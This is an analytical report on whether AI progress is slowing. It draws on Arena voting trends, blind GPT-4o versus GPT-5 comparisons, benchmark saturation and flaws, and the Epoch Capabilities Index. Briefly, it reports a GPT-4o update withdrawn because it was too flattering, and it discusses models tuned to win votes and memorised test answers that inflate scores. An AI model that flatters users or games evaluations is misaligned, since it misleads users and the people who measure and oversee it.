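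The direction of the trend seems secure, but the pace is less certain. Most pairs were on the site only briefly (the typical vote belonged to a pair that lasted about two months), so the sixteen-month climb combines many short, overlapping periods. For the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the slope was lower, at 1.10.

Voters meanwhile kept preferring the same models. When they chose an answer, they picked the stronger model's about two thirds of the time, and that share was flat in 2024, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. It had dropped in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and few models, so the evidence for a stable ranking begins in December 2023. Careless voting can't explain the extra rejections from then on.

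The researchers then repeated the estimate on many different slices of the data:

| Votes included | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter, same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
| All pairs, adjusted for prompt content and conversation | 1.57 |
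| Easy English requests without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Pairs of models with downloadable weights | 2.12 |
| Pairs whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |

The same-voter results matter most for the theory, because a change in who votes can't explain why individual voters became harsher. Newcomers in 2024 were also more likely than those in 2023 to reject both answers on their first recorded vote, presumably because they had already used better AI elsewhere. Seeing stronger models in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise through long experience.

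Three other changes could produce the same trend. A company might give a supposedly frozen model new hidden instructions or a tighter length limit. Either would probably change how much the model writes, and the rise persisted among pairs with stable answer lengths. Arena's programmers also changed the voting page 56 times, but rejections rose between those changes too.

Harder requests are the most serious of the three. The log doesn't include the text of requests, only labels for features such as language, code and difficulty, and adjusting for these labels barely changed the slope. But the labels explain only about 2% of the variation in votes, and "complexity" is a crude record of what a user asked. Chen and colleagues calculated that the trend would vanish if a complete description of the requests explained about twelve times as much of the variation as the labels do, provided the unrecorded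 features had shifted over time as much as the recorded ones. That would be a large hidden change, but nobody can rule it out without the text.

The average rating of the models on Arena rose by 245 points, the gap worked through above. (The researchers give a win rate of 78% rather than 80% because they averaged over every possible pairing.) Four fifths of the model appearances in August 2024 came from models that ranked above every model on the site in May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so someone tracking only whether people found the answers acceptable would have seen no progress.

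The study can't establish whether this explains the reaction to GPT-5, because its data end a year before that launch and a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Arena identifies voters by network address, so it can count an office full of people as one voter, or one person with a laptop and a phone as two. The votes do not show whether people demanded more from an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws. Because the models improved at an almost constant rate, anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data as well as exposure to better AI does.

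After 2024, models seem to have improved faster than users' standards rose. Among votes between the 25 strongest models at each point, Gostev found that rejections fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after o1, and to about 9% by early 2026. Unlike the fixed-pair series, his leaves out weak models and lets newer ones replace older ones. If users' expectations kept rising and their requests kept getting harder, as he thinks they did, the fall understates how much the answers improved.

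The improvement varied by field. On difficult software requests of the kind experts make, rejections fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Models also improved a great deal in mathematics, but less in creative writing, medicine, law and finance. This is roughly what one would expect if developers have made the most progress on tasks where a machine can check the answer.

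### Models that did change

People who say that a chatbot has got worse are sometimes right. The ChatGPT versions from 2023 behaved differently under one name, and in April 2025 users noticed a real change when OpenAI updated GPT-4o without renaming it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI's release records show that the company withdrew the update because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI described the altered model as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

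Chen and colleagues excluded 23 of the 129 model names on Arena because a company could swap the model behind the name or let it search the web. Even dated versions may have changed. Answers from one GPT-4 version from January 2024 became about 4% shorter each month against the same opponents, after adjustment for the language and length of the request. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model, or people may have started asking for different things. Running the same requests through the model on different dates would have shown which explanation was right.

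### Narrowing ratings and the plateau claim

Obegi made the most direct argument from Arena ratings that progress was levelling off. He calculated that the best rating was rising by about 44 points a quarter in early 2025, about 18 by the end of that year and about 13 in February 2026, when the top five models were within 25 points of each other. Extending the trend, he expected that a model trained in early 2027 at a cost of more than $1.2 billion would gain six points, and he concluded that the era of dramatic leaps was over.

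The top models have similar ratings, but this is little evidence for or against a ceiling. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic led with a rating of 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. These ratings imply that Anthropic's model would beat OpenAI's about 53% of the time. A year earlier, the gap between first and fourth was about 97 points, which implies a win rate of 64%.

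Ratings can converge because the leader stops improving and the others catch up, or because every company learns the same methods and improves at the same speed. The best rating keeps rising only in the second case. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117. Over the next three years that gap almost disappeared while the best rating on the site rose by 181 points, so most of the convergence happened during rapid progress.

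Obegi also observed that the best rating itself is rising more slowly. This is harder to dismiss, and later data favour it. In September 2026, a price and performance chart on Arena had Claude Fable 5 at the top with 1,506 and Opus 4.6, a model from February, one point behind. The best rating had gained three points in six months. Other measures kept rising. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists that model, which ranked second when it came out in November 2025, at 152 points on a combined index of many benchmarks and the best model at 173.

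Some of the discrepancy may come from changes in the voting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Those chats contain longer and harder requests, and the site counts a vote only if the user picks one of the two answers. Arena also had to correct for two biases in the new votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It expected scores to shift only slightly, so the change probably doesn't explain a six-month standstill, but it makes a three-point difference meaningless. Even without such changes, a few votes can decide first place. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis in which removing just two votes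 put a different model on top.

Companies may also have learned to tune their models to please Arena's voters. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that training on Arena-style data improves a model's results on Arena-style tests. It also mentions criticism of Meta for using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, though Meta disputed the claims. If such tuning was widespread in early 2025, Obegi's figure of 44 points a quarter partly reflected models getting better at winning votes, and gains would have slowed once every company had learned how to do it.

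### Answers that voters cannot judge

Gostev says that nobody can exhaust a test based on preferences because one model will always be better than the other, but voters must be able to tell which one is better. Suppose a new model matches the old one on nine requests in ten and is always better on the tenth, which is hard. If voters choose at random on the nine easy requests and always recognise the better answer to the hard one, the new model wins 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 rating points. If they recognise the better answer to the hard request only half the time and guess otherwise, the win rate falls to 52.5% and the lead to about 17 points. Making the new model even more capable on the hard request would not increase its lead, so the ratings would level off because of the requests and the voters, regardless of what the models could do.

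Votes on GPT-5 suggest that users don't always prefer the models that do best on other benchmarks. GPT-5's fast chat model tied for first place in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, which ranks models by the votes people cast during ordinary chats. The reasoning version came 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high, after adjustment for the style of the answers. Other benchmarks suggested the opposite order. Scale AI then had annotators write requests to compare GPT-5 with other models, and the reasoning version still lost to eleven of its twelve opponents over more than 800 comparisons. The company also found no convincing evidence that it did better on coding requests.

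These votes are a fair guide to what people like to read in a chat, and a developer who ignored them would lose customers. They are a flawed measure of the frontier because it has advanced largely through reasoning, and here more reasoning lowered a model's rank. Human raters in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) even tended to prefer GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. When the researchers checked 60 turns on which the two models' scores differed, GPT-4o came across as wordier and less engaging.

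Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and has launched a competing leaderboard, claims that hardly anyone on Arena checks facts and that people vote mainly to get free access to good models. It has an interest in saying so, but the general worry is reasonable, because people often ask for a proof or a diagnosis when they couldn't produce one themselves.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5 without the labels

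Surge AI also ran a blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, the two models involved in the user backlash of August 2025. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations on topics that bring out a model's personality, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice, and excluded science and advanced reasoning. Evaluators saw the models only as "A" and "B", and the labels were randomly swapped. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied.

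Surge AI overstates this result by calling it a clear preference. Leaving out ties, the split is about 408 conversations to 366. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, and somewhat more often if an evaluator's separate verdicts tend to agree. The gap is about 17 points on the Elo scale. Flattery was a problem in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. Evaluators found more than half of each model's answers robotic.

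An anonymous developer built a website where anyone could try a similar test over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. It is not known how many people posted, and they may not be representative of everyone who took the test. To stop voters from recognising the models, the developer instructed both to write briefly and without formatting, which removed some of what GPT-4o's admirers liked about it.

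Both comparisons used GPT-5's fast chat model. They suggest that users who were angry at launch greatly exaggerated how much worse the new model was to talk to. But it was also no clear improvement on GPT-4o in casual conversation, which supports the sceptics on that point.

Experts judging technical answers saw a larger difference. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, experts who did not know which model had written each explanation gave GPT-5 an average rating of 3.38 and GPT-4o 2.93, a difference of about half the typical spread between individual ratings. They found GPT-5's explanations more coherent and better grounded in clinical knowledge, and the preference did not depend on which expert was judging.

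## Scores on fixed tests

A fixed test scores answers against a key instead of by votes, so researchers can directly compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Scores on many of these tests have flattened. This is weaker evidence that models are near a ceiling than it looks, although people who hold that view often cite it. One reason, though not the only one, is that the scores have little room left to rise.

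### Why the last gain looks smallest

Researchers often describe the link between a model's ability and its score with a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. Write a for the model's ability and d for the difficulty of a question. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

so a model whose ability matches the difficulty is right half the time. Take a test whose questions are all equally hard, and a first model whose ability is two units below their difficulty. It scores 12%. If each successor gains two units, the next three models score 50%, 88% and 98%. The first two gains are 38 points each and the third is only 10. A fifth model, just as big an improvement as the others, would add less than two points.

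Converting the scores to odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, shows the equal steps again. Each step in this example multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve, but gains in points still shrink near the top. But converting to odds doesn't make a test informative again once models score near the top. On a test of 500 questions, a model that goes from 97% to 98.5% doubles its odds with only seven or eight more right answers, which luck or a few flawed questions could explain.

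SWE-bench Verified, a test of this size, consists of 500 real faults from public software projects, and a model has to write a repair that passes a set of automatic checks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. The two were further apart on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, where Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Sol 64.6%. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found similarly close scores on SWE-bench Verified among models released up to March 2026. The five best at coding were within 1.3 points of each other, but their scores on graduate-level science questions spanned 9.1 points.

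Saturation can also hide years of progress. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-5 scored 87.1% on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions across many subjects, while the older o1 scored 89.3% and the best score in early 2026 was 91.2%. Scores on this test have therefore risen little since o1. If progress had slowed generally, scores on Humanity's Last Exam should have flattened too, but the best score on its 2,700 expert-level questions rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a single year.

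### Four OpenAI models on 615 business questions

Business schools teach with cases, which are long accounts of a decision a firm had to make. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned the instructors' solutions to 238 cases into checklists for 615 questions. Each model read the case and wrote one answer to each question, and a second AI model marked the answer against the checklist. The partial-credit score is the average share of checklist points that an answer covered. The strict score is the share of answers that covered every point.

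| Model | Release | Partial credit | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 80.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 87.2% | 47.6% |

(Patel and colleagues date GPT-5 to January 2026. OpenAI released it in August 2025, so the last step took seven months and not two, which makes it look worse.)

The partial-credit gains shrink from 16.8 points to 4.2 and then to 2.3. The study calls this slowing "expected as scores approach the ceiling", which is partly right. The gains also shrink in the units of the logistic curve, from 0.86 to 0.30 and then to 0.19. In those units, the gain per month was almost 50% higher from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 than in the step before, an increase that the raw points obscure. In the next step, it fell to little more than a third of that rate.

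The strict scores also level off, rising by 19.2 points, then 14.1, then 1.1. A lack of headroom can't explain this, because the last step began at 46.5%, close to where the logistic curve is steepest and a gain in ability should show most clearly.

Chance could explain some of this. If the two most recent results are treated as separate samples, their margins of error allow anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 7. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because all the models answered the same questions. Even a gain of 7 points in seven months would be much slower than the previous step.

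Marking errors could also have created a false ceiling, though they seem unlikely to have produced one near 50% across the whole test on their own. The checklists average nearly 14 points each, so if the marker wrongly rejected 5% of covered points at random, a perfect answer would pass the whole checklist only about half the time, which is roughly where the best models score. But when three trained people marked a sample of answers, the AI marker was more lenient than they were, by 6.4 points on average. In decision analysis, two of the leading models gave complete answers to 85.7% of the questions, so the marker was evidently able to pass complete answers there.

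Anthropic's much larger Claude Fable 5, which the researchers added late in the study, scored 50.9% on the strict measure and 88.0% for partial credit, compared with 49.6% and 88.4% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a big increase in size brought almost no improvement on these questions. Models could still gain points on the checklists, because taking the best of three companies' answers to each question gives 92.8% for partial credit, although picking the highest of three imperfect marks inflates that figure.

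The set-up may have lowered the newer models' scores. Patel and colleagues gave them no tools, one attempt, roughly medium effort and at most 10,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Developers have put much of their recent work into models that use tools over long tasks, and this test would not measure gains from that work. Still, this is the best evidence of a slowdown among the fixed tests here. Written business analysis, done in one attempt, barely improved between August 2025 and March 2026. The study has no results for GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

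Which kind of question improved most can depend on the scoring method. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, scores with partial credit rose 29.0 points on numerical questions and 20.8 points on the others. Under strict scoring, numerical questions gained less, rising 30.4 points compared with 36.2 for the others.

### Faulty questions and false ceilings

If a fifth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores about 80%. As models improve, their scores will level off there, just as they would if the models themselves had reached a limit.

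FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, contained errors that lowered models' scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest, research-level part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If the errors had kept correct answers from earning credit on all 19, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the models in broadly the same order.

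A single grading error matters a lot when scores are low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a grader found to be faulty in January 2026 had rejected correct solutions from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 on one problem. One problem is worth only about two percentage points, but GPT-5 Pro had solved just six in its standard run, so one more would raise its score by a sixth.

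Stanford HAI may overstate the share of invalid questions in GSM8K, an older test of school mathematics. It reports 42%, but its chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of confirmed faults among the 50 questions that a screening method ranked as most likely to be faulty. If the label has that meaning here, the rate for the whole test is probably far lower.

SWE-bench Verified was created to fix flaws in an earlier test. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company had expert engineers review 1,699 problems from the earlier test in 2024, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model could not solve reliably. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had checks that reject working fixes. For example, some checks accepted only one approach when the instructions allowed several.

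Eighty-two problems are 16% of the test, which suggests a false ceiling at around 84%. In February 2026 the best score in Stanford HAI's comparison was 76.8%, and the top ten models all scored in the seventies. Readers could easily have mistaken these close scores for the limit of what language models can do with code.

### Leaks and training towards the test

Scores rose past 84%. Kaliaperumal lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in July 2026, or 15 failures in 500 problems. If the problems were unchanged, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 with defective checks.

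Some of that may be luck, since a check that is too narrow still accepts some repairs. But OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce original human-written repairs, which come from public code that many companies use for training. A model that has memorized the original repair will pass a check that rejects all the alternatives. The defects that first lowered scores may therefore have later raised them for models that had memorized the repairs, so a score of 97% is weak evidence of how much better models have become at programming.

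FrontierMath's problems are private, but OpenAI paid for the test and has access to some of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems then in use, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems held back (25%) and three of the 28 OpenAI could see (11%). These numbers are small, but a leak would have produced a higher rate on the problems OpenAI could see.

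A company can also raise a model's score without seeing the test questions, by training it on similar ones. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar puzzles, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. On Witness, an independent set of puzzles, it only tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, so its skill, though real, seems to have been narrower than the record suggested. Kaliaperumal thinks these results fit a model that had practised on material similar to ARC-AGI-3.

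Keeping questions secret may therefore help less than hoped. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI companies learn from their scores what each test rewards and invest accordingly. Switching from public to private questions narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The researchers chose the market's rules and present the result as a hypothesis. The mechanism is still plausible, because a company can learn what a secret test rewards from its own scores alone.

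### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies the model's tools and memory and sets how many attempts it gets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

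Both scores are legitimate. The higher one shows what OpenAI's model and software can do together, which is what customers care about. The foundation treats the lower one, which is still about double the score of Opus 5 from six weeks earlier, as the fair comparison with other companies' models. If the next model scored 80% on the standard harness, someone who compared that with the 99.9% could mistakenly report a decline.

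Smaller versions of this problem are common. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the puzzles, Stanford HAI lists GPT-5.2 at 43.3% on high effort, 52.9% on extra-high effort and 72.9% in a set-up labelled "Refine". Amin gives Claude Opus 4.6 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while Stanford HAI, which counted only results from one common harness, gives it 75.6%. That 5.2-point gap is larger than the leading models' total gain on Kaliaperumal's list between May and November 2025.

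### How long the tests lasted

| Test | Earlier scores | Latest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.9%, GPT-3, 2020; 86.4%, GPT-4, March 2023 | 91.8%, o1, December 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 49.0%, October 2024; 76.8%, November 2025 | 97.0%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 45.1%, preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
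| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025; 13%, GPT-5 Pro | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Under 10%, 2024 | 38.3%, 2025 |

The final FrontierMath score is for the corrected set of 43 problems, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The corrections can explain only part of the rise, since they affected 19 of the 50 original problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after 14 months.

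Kaliaperumal argues that tests are becoming obsolete faster, but his examples don't show this very well. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, lasted about two years, MMLU roughly four, and SWE-bench Verified about two. A test can also become obsolete quickly without fast progress. If all its questions are about equally hard, a modest gain in ability takes models from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. The same gain would barely change scores on a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

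Scores on SWE-bench Verified show that a flat stretch doesn't necessarily mean progress is nearing a ceiling. The leading scores on Kaliaperumal's list rose only from 72.5% in May 2025 to 74.9% with GPT-5 in August and 76.8% in November, but eight months later the top score was 97%. He estimates that the odds of solving a problem grew about 5.8-fold a year over the whole period, though the growth was uneven. His list mixes companies' own results with independent ones, and leaked fixes may have inflated the later scores, so the late jump was probably smaller than it appears.

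### Moved goalposts or restored headroom

When a test is no longer useful, someone writes a harder one. Sceptics can fairly object that this makes progress look faster than it is. Designers pick questions that current models fail, so scores start low and have plenty of room to rise, and every developer then focuses on the new test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* recounts that the company had urged everyone to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, where the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since had to audit that test for faults as well. Because a test needs answers that someone can mark, the replacements also tend to come from mathematics, code and puzzles. A series of new tests could therefore show rapid progress in these fields even if models had stopped improving at most other work.

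Enthusiasts have the opposite complaint, that critics respond to every solved test by producing one that models fail. ARC-AGI is an example. In February 2026 the best score on its second version was 84.6%. The third version came out in March, and the best model scored about 0.5% on it, although no model had got worse.

New tests don't cancel the results of old ones. A model that struggles with Humanity's Last Exam can still answer the MMLU questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Epoch AI published Tier 4 more than a year before Astra was tested on it, so the standard for success wasn't changed after the result was known. A low starting score leaves room for improvement but doesn't cause it. If mathematical ability had stopped rising with GPT-5 Pro, the best score on Tier 4 would have stayed near 13%, apart from the effect of the corrections.

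The defenders have the better argument on whether progress has stopped, because in mathematics, at least, it plainly hadn't. The sceptics' objection is stronger on how fast and how broadly models are improving, because scores on an old test and its replacement aren't directly comparable. To measure a change of pace, researchers need results from models tested on both, so that they can put the two tests on one scale, as the combined indices try to do.

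## Combined capability indices and tests for a change of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put old and new tests on one scale. It gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explain the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the research. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding any model with results on three or fewer.

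### Joining an easy test to a hard one

The method depends on some models having taken more than one test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test. A middle model scores 88% on the same test and 12% on a hard one, and a new model scores 88% on the hard test. The old and new models have no test in common, but they can still be compared because the middle model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is.

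The formula comes from the statistics of school examinations, where it is known as the two-parameter logistic model:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the chance of a right answer or, in the ECI, the expected score on a whole benchmark. The model's ability is θ (theta), and b is the test's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope a describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. It is large for a test whose questions are similarly hard and small for one that mixes easy and hard questions. In the simpler formula for fixed tests, the letter a stood for ability.

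If a is 1 for both tests in the example, a score of 88% puts a model two units above a test's difficulty, and 12% puts it two units below. The hard test is therefore four units harder than the easy one, and the new model's ability is six units higher than the old one's. With real data, a program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. It doesn't use release dates or figures for training computation, so the method doesn't force the estimated abilities to rise over time.

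### What a point means

As with Elo ratings, only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero point and unit size. Ho and colleagues tied their scale to WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On any one test, a gain of a given number of index points multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, whatever its starting score. Epoch AI therefore says that a rise from 140 to 150 should, in theory, be as impressive as a rise from 100 to 110. This assumes that test results follow the logistic curve, but real results do so only roughly. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25% on average, not zero, and faulty questions can keep a perfect model below 100%.

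The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single number explained on average 81% of the variation between models. The predictions were less accurate where companies had specialised. Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

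### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the models that had set a record when they came out. The line fit best with the bend at April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. That is a rise from about 8 ECI points a year to about 16, if the units are converted using the two models that fix the ECI scale.

To test how far to trust such a result, they also simulated AI progress with and without a sudden acceleration and counted how often their method reported one. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so it can't settle the question alone. In the real data, the pace rose by a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 they had set for a detection.

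Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It also found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Resampling the data repeatedly gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. A line with a bend usually fitted the resampled data better than a straight line. The date of the bend was far less certain, ranging from March 2023 to August 2024.

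That whole range falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, but reasoning models could still explain the acceleration. Both studies required the two halves of the fitted line to meet, so neither line could jump. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, the best-fitting line would have to steepen before their release. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was almost five points higher in September 2024, and if both lines are extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024. A jump in the autumn would therefore appear in a continuous line as a bend in roughly the spring.

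Epoch AI's study of April 2026 allowed for such a jump. Its four measures of capability were the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete (as measured by the research organisation METR), an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five could grow steeper over time, and the most extreme of them reached infinity at a finite date.

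A flexible curve can always fit past data, so the researchers judged the candidate curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured its error on later scores. They then repeated this process, adding one score at a time, until they had used all the data. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months. Finally, they removed observations to see whether the ranking's top curve changed, and treated any curves that sometimes ranked first as joint winners.

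On the ECI, task length and mathematics, the pair of separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is much stronger evidence of past acceleration than of the future pace of progress. The study also notes that reasoning models appeared at about the same time as heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, and its data cannot separate these causes.

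WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line best predicted its scores. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers have not been training models for these conditions, which is a plausible reason for the exception. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been easy to miss.

The three positive results are also not fully independent. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses FrontierMath, which is also in the ECI. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, the fields that developers have trained for most. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. The evidence therefore supports an acceleration in the fields that these tests cover, but is limited for law, management or writing good prose.

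The study was designed to look for acceleration, and none of its eight curves levels off smoothly, as capability would near a ceiling. A simple check for levelling off is to fit a straight line to all the record scores since September 2024. If the frontier had begun to flatten, the line would pass above the most recent scores. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the last three records are slightly above the line. GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after the researchers downloaded the data, also scored above it, at about 167 compared with a projected 165.3.

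### GPT-5 against GPT-4, and against o3

The index makes it possible to measure GPT-5 against each of the models that people had in mind when they judged it.

| From | To | Gain in points | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 23.8 | 877 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 | 464 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 20.0 | 413 | 18 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 2.9 | 113 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | about 17 | 392 | 16 |

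On this index, GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only three above o3, so it isn't surprising that people who moved from GPT-4 and people who moved from o3 disagreed about the release. At 15 points a year, roughly the pace since the spring of 2024, a model released 113 days after o3 should have gained about 4.6 points. GPT-5 gained less than two thirds of that, so the critics who found it underwhelming compared with o3 were right about the size of the step.

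Their conclusion that progress was slowing was less well supported, because o3 was unusually good for its date. It scored 1.4 points above Epoch AI's trend line, while GPT-5 was within 0.1 points of it. Measurement error could also explain the apparent shortfall. Epoch AI gives o3 a 90% range of 145.3 to 148.5, so GPT-5's lead could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.7 points, and at 4.7 there would be no shortfall.

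Half a year of data is not enough to tell a slowdown from a pause between strong models. The case for a slowdown looked stronger by October 2025. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation, set the next record that month but scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5. From o3 in April to GPT-5 Pro in October, the frontier rose at less than 7 points a year, close to the rate before reasoning models. Over the next 198 days, up to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose at 21 points a year. Both periods fit the same straight line, given the usual scatter.

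The longest standstill on the index came much earlier, when GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 by less than a point. The table shows that the frontier gained only about 4 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then another 20 in the 14 months to GPT-5. The standstill partly reflects how far ahead of its competitors GPT-4 was, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way. Still, the index gave more support to claims of a plateau in early 2024 than in August 2025, and those earlier claims would have been wrong within months.

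These scores can also be used to check Altman's promise that GPT-5 would be as large a leap as GPT-4 had been. Epoch AI's published tables have no score for the original GPT-3, but the edition with data to December 2025 gives 104.6 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 scored about 21 points higher than InstructGPT, and GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. The InstructGPT estimate is rough, with a range of about 80 to 110, and the original GPT-3 would probably have scored lower. Epoch AI also compared the two leaps on individual benchmarks that people cared about at the time, and found dramatic improvements in both. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 therefore roughly fulfils the promise, but its three-point gain over o3 falls far short of it.

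### How frequent releases shrink each step

If progress is steady, the gain from one release to the next is the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years between them. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from data of 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, a release after seven weeks should gain about 1.9 points, and a release after 34 months, the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4, about 40.

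According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median model led for about seven weeks. o1 led for the second-longest period, just over three months.

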